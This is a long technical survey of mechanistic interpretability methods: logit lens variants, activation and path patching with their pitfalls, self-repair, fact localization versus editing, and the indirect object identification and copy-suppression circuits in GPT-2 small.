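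When an early head's output is later erased, direct logit attribution counts the writing and the erasing as separate contributions, and each can look important. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", it gives the early head a high score for favouring "bottom" over "top". Janiak and colleagues gave the head unrelated text as input 300 times, and its score hardly changed, so the head was not using the prompt to choose between the words. Four other high-scoring heads passed the same test because their scores changed a great deal.

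This example involves only one head in one small model, but the precautions take little effort. Janiak and colleagues advise averaging over prompts with different correct answers and checking the result with activation patching. Swapping the names in IOI prompts already gives some protection, because a head that always favours "Mary" over "John" favours the correct answer in one version of the sentence and the wrong answer equally in the other.

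### Reading layers and single units

The logit lens applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream after an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. For the logit difference, this gives a running total of the direct contributions up to that layer. The logit lens shows at which layer an answer becomes readable, assuming that all layers represent information in the same way. This assumption is reasonable near the end of the network but less so near the beginning.

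Anthropic's Jacobian lens, from July 2026, corrects for this. As *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains, the lens uses a matrix J for each layer. J records how much each number in the final stream changes, at the same position or a later one, when a number in that layer's stream changes slightly. The researchers average these rates of change over positions and over a thousand prompts. To read a stream h, they compute

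scores = unembedding × normalise(J × h)

and list the tokens with the highest scores. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h unchanged. An older alternative, the tuned lens, also fits a linear map to each layer but trains it to match the model's output, and it tends to skip to the answer without showing the steps before it.

The main advantage of the lens is that it shows these intermediate steps. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. In the middle of the copied text, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine" in later layers and "seven" later still, though none of these words appeared in the output. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers.

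Because of the averaging, a reading also shows only what an activation tends to make the model output across many texts, and the model may use it differently in the text at hand. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Neel Nanda points out that the lens finds the variables in a computation but reveals little about how the model computes them. He expects false positives and considers the lens better for generating hypotheses than for validating them. His team reproduced many of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 prompts, so the lens at least needs little data to generate hypotheses. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, computes a separate matrix for each group, and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, it revealed intermediate steps more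 reliably.

A comment on Nanda's review describes a different approach from 2025 that extends direct logit attribution. Direct logit attribution freezes the final scale at its value for a given input, and this approach does the same to the nonlinear parts of the whole network. The output is then an exact linear function of the input's token vectors, but only for that input.

*DECODE* (2026) describes how researchers now use language models to find the theme in the texts that most activate a learned feature, because there are too many features for people to do this themselves. It also warns that these models are prone to unfaithful explanations. Some features also have arbitrary gaps. A feature may seem to track a concept, but on certain examples another feature activates in its place.

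The theme shared by the sentences that most activate a BERT neuron depends on the dataset they come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined neuron 221 in the last layer. The Quora questions that activated it most were about the meaning of songs, the Wikipedia sentences began with dates, and the sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Annotators who did not know how each set of ten sentences had been chosen agreed on a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

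Random directions in BERT's activation space did as well as neurons, with agreed patterns in 82% of cases. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT placing similar sentences close together and each dataset in its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close to each other and share a theme, even if the direction represents nothing. A clear theme is thus weak evidence that a neuron represents something, and the obvious remedy is to look at several datasets.

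### A quick search for the IOI circuit

The TransformerLens tutorial uses several of these methods in sequence, working backwards from the output. The logit lens shows almost no preference for the right name until layer 7. The attention heads in layer 9 add nearly all of this preference, and later layers reduce it. Splitting the preference by layer shows that the MLPs add very little directly, which is evidence against the hypothesis that an MLP deletes the repeated name.

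Splitting the attribution further by head shows that only a handful of the 144 heads have a large direct effect. L9H6 and L9H9 contribute most to the right name, while L10H7 and L11H10 lower its logit relative to the wrong name's. L10H7 alone multiplies the odds of the wrong name over the right one by about seven.

The attention patterns show that both the helpful and the harmful heads attend mainly to "Mary". Direct logit attribution distinguishes the two groups by their effect on the output, but it doesn't show which tokens they attend to. Together, the two methods suggest that one group copies the name it attends to and the other suppresses it. They also support the rival hypothesis, in which something has already directed the heads away from "John".

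The tutorial has not yet shown what directs these heads, because the heads that direct them act only through other heads. It uses activation patching to locate them, then returns to attention patterns to guess what they do. The heads in the middle layers attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John", as expected if they pick up the information that the name is repeated. One early head attends from the second "John" to the first, which is also expected, but two others attend from the second "John" to the word after the first.

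The two heads are better explained as induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to the token after it. Their attention to "and" therefore need not mean that the word is important to the task. Induction heads normally help the model continue repeated text. Nanda tests the explanation on random token sequences that are repeated once, and the heads again attend to the token after the earlier copy. He suggests that the model reuses them in IOI because they respond only when something is repeated.

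The same check finds many other induction heads in GPT-2 small that have no apparent role in IOI, and Nanda cannot explain why the model uses some and not others. The search also missed the backup heads that take over after an ablation.

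## Activation patching as a causal test

Activation patching can find components that direct logit attribution misses, such as the heads that make GPT-2 small less likely to predict "John". The researcher replaces one activation in a run with the same activation from a run on another input, lets the model compute everything that follows, and measures how much the output changes. The replacement is the only intervention, so it must have caused any change in the output. The interpretation of that effect depends on the choice of inputs, which run receives the patch, and how the researcher scores the change.

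### From mediation analysis to causal tracing

The method comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes through which a treatment acts. Suppose a drug affects an illness but also causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which also affects the illness. The total effect is the whole change in the patients' health. The direct effect is the change that would remain if they took no more aspirin than before, and the indirect effect is the change the extra aspirin would cause without the drug.

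Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, like the aspirin in the drug example. In their example, a model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1% of the time, a ratio of "he" to "she" of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to 13.1, and this change is the total effect. To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but gave the neuron the value it takes when the word is "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its value for "nurse". Researchers can run a network on the same sentence as often as they like, whereas a doctor can never see how the same patient would have fared both with and without the drug.

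Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the same idea, which they called causal tracing, to look for facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. They took prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the encoding of the subject's name to hide which landmark was meant. They then restored one internal state at a time to its original value. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. At that token, the MLPs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6, so Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

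### Three runs and a score

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs, which go as follows for IOI.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Mary", so the right answer is now "John".
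3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted sentence again, but one component's output takes its saved value from the clean run.

The score is the share of the lost behaviour that the patch restores:

share restored = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

LD is the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", in all three runs. Suppose it is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and −0.7 in the patched run. The patch has then restored (−0.7 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.4, or 40%, of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect on LD, and a score of 1 means it restored LD to its clean value. A head that normally lowers LD, and so favours the wrong answer, gets a negative score. The scores of different components need not add up to 1, because one component's output may be another's input.

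### Restoring and corrupting

The patch can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising and the clean-to-corrupted direction denoising, whether or not the corruption involves random noise. Denoising tests whether restoring a clean activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while noising tests whether the model needs that activation to keep the behaviour.

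Two small circuits show how much the results of these tests can differ. In each, a component C combines the outputs of A and B, which are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In the first circuit, C is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. In the second, C is an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. In both circuits, C therefore outputs 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

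| Gate | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 AND 0 = 0: no effect | 0 AND 1 = 0: the output breaks |
| OR | 1 OR 0 = 1: the output returns | 0 OR 1 = 1: no effect |

The results for B are the same. A researcher who only restores activations would miss both inputs of the AND gate, and one who only corrupts them would miss both inputs of the OR gate. In a transformer, a head that depends on an earlier head can behave like an AND gate, while redundant heads behave like an OR gate.

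A failed restoration is therefore easy to misread. In the AND gate, A holds half of the relevant information, but restoring A alone has no effect. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, nevertheless says that if the output does not change, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. Patching A and B together would reveal them in either gate, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and far more groups of three or four.

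A successful restoration generally identifies a cross-section of the circuit through which the information passes, not the whole circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the completion. Restoring the neuron alone repairs it, even if the earlier parts stay corrupted, because the neuron's saved value already includes the result of every step before it.

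Patching one component at a time can also leave it unclear how two components interact. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider a head A that feeds a head B. Patching A makes B recompute its output, while patching B leaves A at its clean value. Neither experiment shows whether changing A would alter the size of B's effect on the logits, so two different mechanisms could produce the same results for every single-head patch but different results when both heads are patched together.

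Kadu and colleagues' test takes four readings, with B's output at its clean value and at a replacement value, first with A clean and then with A changed. They applied it to the IOI circuit, with S-Inhibition Heads as A and Name Mover Heads as B. Changing the S-Inhibition Head altered the effect of the Name Mover's output by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, and a preregistered repetition on 24 new prompts met their size criteria in all eight templates. The effect measured on one head therefore carried over when the other was changed, but they still treat the result as exploratory because their comparison with control heads was unresolved.

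### How the set-up changes the answer

Patching can only trace what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find the components that deal with the person, but not those that establish the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing in both runs.

The choice of corruption had a large effect when Zhang and Nanda searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They restored each head in turn, averaged the effect over 500 sentences, and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they corrupted the sentence by changing the second "John" to "Mary" and measured the logit difference, they found three of the four S-Inhibition Heads but only one of the three Name Mover Heads. When they instead replaced the first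 two names with random ones and kept the second "John", they found all three Name Mover Heads but no S-Inhibition Heads, so either search alone would have missed a main part of the circuit. Presumably the first corruption mainly changes the signal about which name is repeated, which the S-Inhibition Heads carry, while the second changes the names that the Name Mover Heads copy.

The prompts can also differ by random noise, as in causal tracing. Noise is convenient because it needs no matching second prompt, but it gives the model an input unlike its training data. On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the effect of the MLPs around layer 16. Swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, produced a much weaker peak. Across the settings Zhang and Nanda tried, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

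Their IOI experiments suggest one reason. On clean sentences, the Name Mover Heads put 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. With noise on the second "John", this fell to 0.26, with 0.21 on the other name. Restoring the values of the S-Inhibition Heads recovered the whole logit difference when the corruption was a swapped name, but only 49% of it when the corruption was noise. The noise had evidently disturbed something else that the Name Mover Heads rely on. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens where possible, but they call this evidence tentative and do not dismiss earlier results obtained with noise. On addition and subtraction in another model, GPT-J, swapped numbers gave sharper peaks than noise did, so noise does not always exaggerate.

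The metric matters most for heads that oppose the right answer. In the corrupted run with the swapped name, the model gives the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so no patch can lower it by more than that. Restoring L11H10, one of the opposing heads, lowered it by 0.022, too little to meet Zhang and Nanda's threshold. The logit difference has no such floor, and it revealed the head. Probability also exaggerates some helpful effects. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is even worse for a search, because the whole improvement can appear to come from whichever component happens to push the right answer into first place. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest calculating several metrics, and they trust the logit difference most when these disagree.

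A researcher also has to decide how many layers to patch at once. Causal tracing usually restores the MLPs of several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and summing the effects over the same window. Like Meng and colleagues, they corrupted the input with noise and measured effects by probability. The peak effect of joint patching was 1.40 times the summed effect for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The peak for single layers was fairly weak. The layers may produce some effects only in combination, as in the AND gate, or the wider patch may block corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them. A strong result for a window is therefore evidence about the whole window and doesn't show that its middle layer matters most.

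### Self-repair

Corrupting or ablating a component gives a misleading result if other parts of the model compensate, as the backup heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit do for the Name Mover Heads. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads were caused by dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network and so would favor models with redundant components.

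McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, ablated one layer at a time, and measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's top answer before and after the ablation. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

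In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads on ordinary text in several model families. They measured self-repair as the difference between a head's direct contribution to the correct logit and the drop in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. Self-repair varied too much from token to token for any fixed correction to work. It sometimes exceeded the head's own contribution, so the model did better without the head.

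Backup heads account for only part of this compensation. Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this restores about 30% of a head's direct effect. Another part comes from neurons that normally erase some of the head's output and now have less to erase. Rushing and Nanda also question whether the IOI backup heads are dedicated backups. On more general text, these heads sometimes copy names without ablation, and in IOI they start copying names when they receive the input that the Name Mover Heads normally get. They may simply be additional name-copying heads that contribute little when earlier heads have already copied the name.

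In many newer models, layers partly cancel each other even when nobody intervenes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, and reverses more when that layer wrote more. Ablating a layer in such a model should therefore also remove some of the reversal, so the measured effect would be smaller than the layer's contribution. The pattern doesn't appear in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads in the IOI circuit.

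A null ablation result therefore doesn't show that a component is irrelevant, because a substitute may have hidden its role. Researchers can reveal that role by restoring the component in a corrupted run, as in the OR gate, or by ablating it together with the suspected substitutes. Compensation is a less serious problem for finding circuits than for measuring them. If the model compensates for 70% of a large effect, the remaining 30% may still stand out, because most components have almost no effect on a given task. Rushing and Nanda expect mistakes mainly about borderline components.

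### Damage that looks like a role

A large effect can also mislead. When Zhang and Nanda looked for where GPT-2 recalls facts, they set aside the high scores of the first three layers because GPT-2's first MLP is necessary for every task.

The logit difference can hide this kind of damage. In the earlier example, it was 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run. If a patch scrambles the model so badly that it has no preference between the names, the logit difference becomes 0, and the formula gives (0 + 3.5) / 7 = 0.5. The patch appears to have restored half of the behaviour when it has only destroyed the preference for "John". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer separately, because a real restoration makes "Mary" more probable, while this patch mostly makes "John" less probable.

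Running the same ablation on unrelated text is another useful control. If the model fails there too, the component may still take part in IOI, but the experiment gives no evidence that its role is specific. Rushing and Nanda also recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream most, or holding the normalisation fixed. Patching between two natural sentences disrupts the model less, although the patched value may still conflict with the rest of the run. Patching only some directions within an activation can also act through pathways that are normally dormant, which is a further risk.

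### Finding a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues reasoned that if patching has found where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there should be a good way to change the fact. They designed ROME, a method that rewrites one fact by making a small change to the weights of a single MLP. For example, it can make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. They used their average tracing results to choose which layer to edit. The edits worked, and they took this as support for their account of where facts are stored.

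Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the link holds for individual facts, with edits succeeding more often where the tracing effect is stronger. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J answers correctly, then used ROME to edit each one at nine layers. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

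Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, in case writing in a new fact might be too different from finding an old one. These included erasing the fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject's name, which is almost exactly what causal tracing does. Across all these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance.

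The results undermine the practice of confirming a fact's location by editing there. ROME achieved an average success score above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so its success at the traced layer is weak evidence of where the fact was. These high scores also left little variation for tracing to predict, but the finding held for other measures of success, for a second dataset, and when facts were located by setting activations to zero.

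Hase and colleagues do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong about where information flows. Tracing measures which activations carry a fact during a run, whereas editing tests where a change to the weights can override that fact, which may be possible at many layers. Tracing also highlighted the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. The study covers short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the relationship between tracing results and editing success could differ for other behaviours or larger models.

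### Sweeps and predictions

Patching is exploratory when a researcher patches every component in turn to see which ones matter. The IOI example has 14 tokens, so patching each of GPT-2 small's heads at each position takes 2,016 runs for one pair of prompts. Researchers usually begin with the residual stream, which takes only 168 runs for 12 layers, and then look more closely where they see an effect. In large models, they may use gradients to approximate the results. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring with prompts that differ in one small respect, because this gives the best clue to what each component tracks.

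The same operation becomes confirmatory when the researcher first states what a patch should do and which result would count against the hypothesis. The usual test patches many components at once. If a proposed circuit contains everything the model needs for IOI, corrupting all the components outside it should leave the preference for "Mary" intact. The corrupted activations should come from a prompt that differs widely from the IOI sentence, such as one with three unrelated names, because any information the two prompts share survives the corruption.

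A prediction can also be about the model's internals. If the S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Mover Heads' attention, restoring the S-Inhibition Heads in a corrupted run should return that attention to "Mary". In Zhang and Nanda's experiment with swapped names, the attention returned almost completely. But ordinary patching lets a change spread through every later layer, so this result cannot show that the connection is direct.

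## Path patching and the indirect object identification circuit

Activation patching measures a component's combined effect on the logits through every route, while direct logit attribution measures only its direct effect. Wang and colleagues wanted to find which heads act directly on the Name Mover Heads, so they developed path patching, which isolates a route between two components inside the network.

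In a hypothetical example, head A writes 1 to the residual stream on an IOI sentence and 0 on another sentence. Head B, a layer later, writes twice whatever A wrote, and head C, a layer after that, reads the sum, 1 + 2 = 3. Patching A with its value from the other sentence also changes B's output to 0, so C's input falls from 3 to 0. If the researcher holds B's output at 2 while patching A, C's input falls only to 2. The direct path from A to C therefore accounts for 1 of the 3 units, and the path through B accounts for the other 2.

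### The four passes

Path patching applies this to the whole network. It needs one sender head and one or more receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits. Wang and colleagues used an IOI sentence as the original input and the same sentence with three unrelated names as the new input. For each pair of sentences, the researcher does the following.

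1. Run the model on the new sentence and cache the output of every head.
2. Run the model on the original sentence and cache the same outputs.
3. Run the original sentence again, but give the sender its output from the new sentence and freeze every other head at its output from the original one. Let the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute. Save the value that each receiver would take.
4. Run the original sentence a last time with the sender back to normal, but set the receivers to their saved values. Let everything after them recompute, and measure the logit difference.

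Freezing the other heads in the third pass stops them from passing on the sender's change. In the fourth pass, the new sentence affects the model only through the receivers, so any change in the logit difference must come from the sender's effect on the receivers, which can then reach the logits by any route. Wang and colleagues tested each head as the sender and averaged the results over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

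Wang and colleagues call a path direct if it passes through no other attention head. It may still run through several MLPs, because the MLPs recompute in the third pass. Some later studies use the name "path patching" for a looser procedure. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves the other heads unfrozen, and acknowledges that its score includes paths through intermediate components and can't establish that two heads communicate directly.

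### A hypothesis as a set of paths

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) turned the method into a general test. A hypothesis in their framework is a list of the paths from input to output that matter for a behaviour on a stated set of inputs. To test it, they corrupt every path not on the list at once and expect the output to stay the same, whereas Wang and colleagues corrupted one path and looked for damage.

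Each path needs its own copy of the input for this to work. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to the stream:

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times, once for each path through the network, so the researcher can label the occurrences separately:

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If all four are equal, this is the ordinary network. To test the claim that f₁ makes no use of what f₀ wrote, the researcher sets x₃ to a different input and leaves the others alone. The score compares the resulting change with the change under a baseline hypothesis in which none of the paths in question matter:

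proportion explained = 1 − (average change under the hypothesis / average change under the baseline)

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test the standard account of induction heads in a small model with two layers of attention and no MLPs. The account says that a head in the first layer marks each position with the token before it, and an induction head in the second layer uses the mark to find which token followed the current one the last time it appeared. The paths in this account explained only 28.2% of what two induction heads contributed to the model's predictions. Some first-layer heads attend to their own position and pass on the same token in another form, and including those paths raised the figure to 48.6%. Letting the heads match up to three preceding tokens raised it to 55.2%.

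The researchers then looked at the words on which the hypothesis still failed. Many were names such as "Newport" that had occurred earlier in the text, whatever came before them. One of the heads apparently also makes any earlier token somewhat more likely to recur, and adding the paths needed for this raised the score to 73.5%. A longer list of paths will usually score higher, so the score is hard to interpret without the length of the list. The example is persuasive because the failures pointed to a second function of the head.

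A high score shows that the listed paths are sufficient, but the model may also use others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. Any list that contains a majority of these components gets a perfect score, even if it omits the rest.

### From the logits to the Name Mover Heads

*The Same But Different* (2024) notes that path patching only identifies which heads are important. In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues therefore alternated between using path patching to find important heads and running other experiments to learn what those heads do.

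Wang and colleagues began with the final residual stream as the receiver. This search identified the three Name Mover Heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, and the two heads that oppose the right answer, L10H7 and L11H10. To test whether the Name Mover Heads copy whatever name they attend to, they compared each head's attention to a name with how strongly its output pointed towards that name's logit. Over 500 sentences, the correlation was above 0.81 for both names, so a head that attended more to "John" in a sentence also tended to promote "John" more.

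All three heads also passed the copy score test, which calculates what a head would write if it attended fully to a name. The calculation uses the head's weights and the residual stream just after the first MLP, so it does not depend on where the head attends in IOI sentences. But it ignores anything that the layers between the first MLP and the head add at the name's position.

The two opposing heads passed a reversed version of the test. In 98% of cases, the name was among the five tokens they would suppress most, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them Negative Name Mover Heads and speculated that they hedge the model's predictions, which would limit the loss when a confident answer is wrong.

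### What steers the Name Mover Heads

Earlier heads can influence a Name Mover Head through its values, keys or queries. Wang and colleagues set the values aside because the head seemed to copy the name unchanged. They set the keys aside because "Mary" comes early in the sentence, before any name has repeated, so its key probably contains little about the task. That left the query at the end of the sentence. Path patching into the queries found four heads, L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10, called S-Inhibition Heads because they reduce the Name Mover Heads' attention to "John".

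Their attention to the second "John" averages 0.51, and they signal both which name and which position to avoid. To measure the two signals separately, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. For example, swapping the first two names moves the first "John" but leaves "John" as the repeated name. The researchers used ordinary activation patching because the Name Mover Heads affect one another, and freezing them would have hidden those effects. The logit difference was as follows:

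| Repeated name in the altered sentence | First occurrence in the same place | First occurrence in the other name's place |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone makes the model prefer "John", while reversing the name signal alone does not. A simple sum fits all six results with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

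logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Position is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed signal. Name is 1 for the top row of the table, 0 for the middle row and −1 for the bottom row. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, bases its reference model of the task on these two signals.

It remained unclear what the position signal consists of. Adding text at the start of the altered sentences made no difference, which counted against absolute position, so Wang and colleagues expected the signal to be mainly the distance between the two occurrences of the name. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split the output of the attention heads in layer 5 into learned features and removed them one at a time. Three features mattered noticeably, and all three seemed to respond to repeated names according to whether the name had first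 occurred before or after "and". This suggested that the signal depends on the name's position relative to "and" rather than on the distance between its occurrences.

The researchers tested the idea without the autoencoder. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from sentences that had different names and extra text, both at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its logit difference, where 0% corresponds to setting those outputs to zero. If distance were the signal, the extra text between the occurrences should have lowered this figure much more. Changing only "and" to "alongside" left just 43%. The word "and" therefore matters a great deal, though the remaining 43% suggests that the model treats "alongside" as a partial substitute or uses another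 cue.

### Where the signal comes from

The S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John" but carry information about the first, so an earlier head must have moved that information. Wang and colleagues path patched into their queries, keys and values, and found the largest effects through the values. Two of the four heads with notable effects, L0H1 and L3H0, attend from the second "John" to the first, which suggested that they detect duplicates. The other two, L5H5 and L6H9, attend to the token after the first "John", as induction heads would.

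The test again used sequences of 100 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once. L0H1 and L3H0 were among the three heads that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token. The induction heads, L5H5 and L6H9, were among the five that attended most to the token after that copy, and among the 20 that contributed most to predicting the next token. Induction also requires an earlier head that marks each position with the preceding token. Path patching into the keys of the two induction heads identified L2H2 and L4H11, which had the highest scores of all heads for attending to the previous token.

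*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) supports one of these links with an analysis of GPT-2's weights. It tested which heads write information that later heads are set up to read. L4H11 ranked first among the heads that write to the keys of each induction head it identified.

Wang and colleagues added three more heads that act through the S-Inhibition Heads' keys. L0H10 resembles a Duplicate Token Head, and L5H8 and L5H9 resemble Induction Heads, but their attention is more diffuse. With these and the backup heads, the circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

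| Group | Heads | Where they act | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | L2H2, L4H11 | After the first "John" | Mark the position as following "John" |
| Duplicate Token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Second "John" | Signal the repetition and where the name first occurred |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Second "John" | Do the same by way of the token after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | End | Steer attention away from "John" |
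| Name Mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | End | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | L10H7, L11H10 | End | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | End | Copy "Mary" if the Name Movers are missing |

The evidence for these roles is uneven. Induction heads normally promote the token after the earlier copy, which here would be "and". In IOI, the S-Inhibition Heads instead use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John", and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how. They found the backup heads by repeating the search for direct effects after removing the Name Mover Heads, then kept eight heads above an arbitrary 2% threshold. Only four of the eight normally behave much like Name Mover Heads. Among the other four, L11H2 pays more attention to the first "John" and promotes that name.

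Wang and colleagues also could not explain why the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John". Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, partly explain this for L8H6. They decomposed all the weight matrices of GPT-2 small into simple parts, each of which reads one direction and writes another. In L3H0 and L5H5 they found parts associated with repeated names and with induction, which feed both L8H6's values and a query-key pair that helps set its attention. When they deleted that pair from the weights, L8H6 attended much less to the second "John". The deletion is causal evidence that the pair matters, but the links between heads rest mostly on estimates of how well their parts match. The decomposition is also coarse in places. For example, one part of L5H5 responds to any token that follows a name, but the circuit seems to need a part that responds specifically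 to the token after "John".

The MLPs are a larger gap. Removing the first one reverses the model's preference between the names. Removing any other one has little effect, yet removing all the others together also reverses the preference, with a logit difference of −1.1. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) likewise finds that the MLPs play a secondary role in IOI, apart from the first. But the group result shows that the model can't do the task with attention alone. The later MLPs may substitute for one another, or removing all eleven may break the model. Since path patching lets signals pass through MLPs, the MLPs could also be transforming the signal on almost any link in the circuit.

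### Copy suppression

Studying L10H7 on ordinary text gave a better account of the negative heads. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, propose that L10H7 acts in general against tokens that the model is about to repeat. The mechanism has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text.
2. L10H7 attends back to that token.
3. L10H7 lowers the token's logit.

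After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier parts of the model predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. In IOI, the Name Mover Heads predict "Mary", which also appears earlier in the prompt, so L10H7 suppresses the right answer. The head looks harmful in IOI because copying is correct in every IOI template.

McDougall and colleagues checked for each step in a sample from the 5% of predictions that L10H7 improved most in a large set of web text. All three steps were present in 80% of the sample. The head's weights provided further evidence. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when L10H7 attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. When the query represents a token that the model is predicting, the head's attention weights match it best to that same token in 95.7% of cases. GPT-2 uses one matrix both to encode tokens and to compute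 logits, so the head might just have been matching similar tokens. A control in which the query represented a token the model had read, rather than one it was predicting, gave much weaker matches.

The most demanding test removed everything that L10H7 does except copy suppression. The researchers kept only the part of its output that lowers the attended token, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They then compared the change in the model's predictions with the change from ablating the head's direct effect completely:

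effect explained = 1 − (change with copy suppression kept / change with the direct effect ablated)

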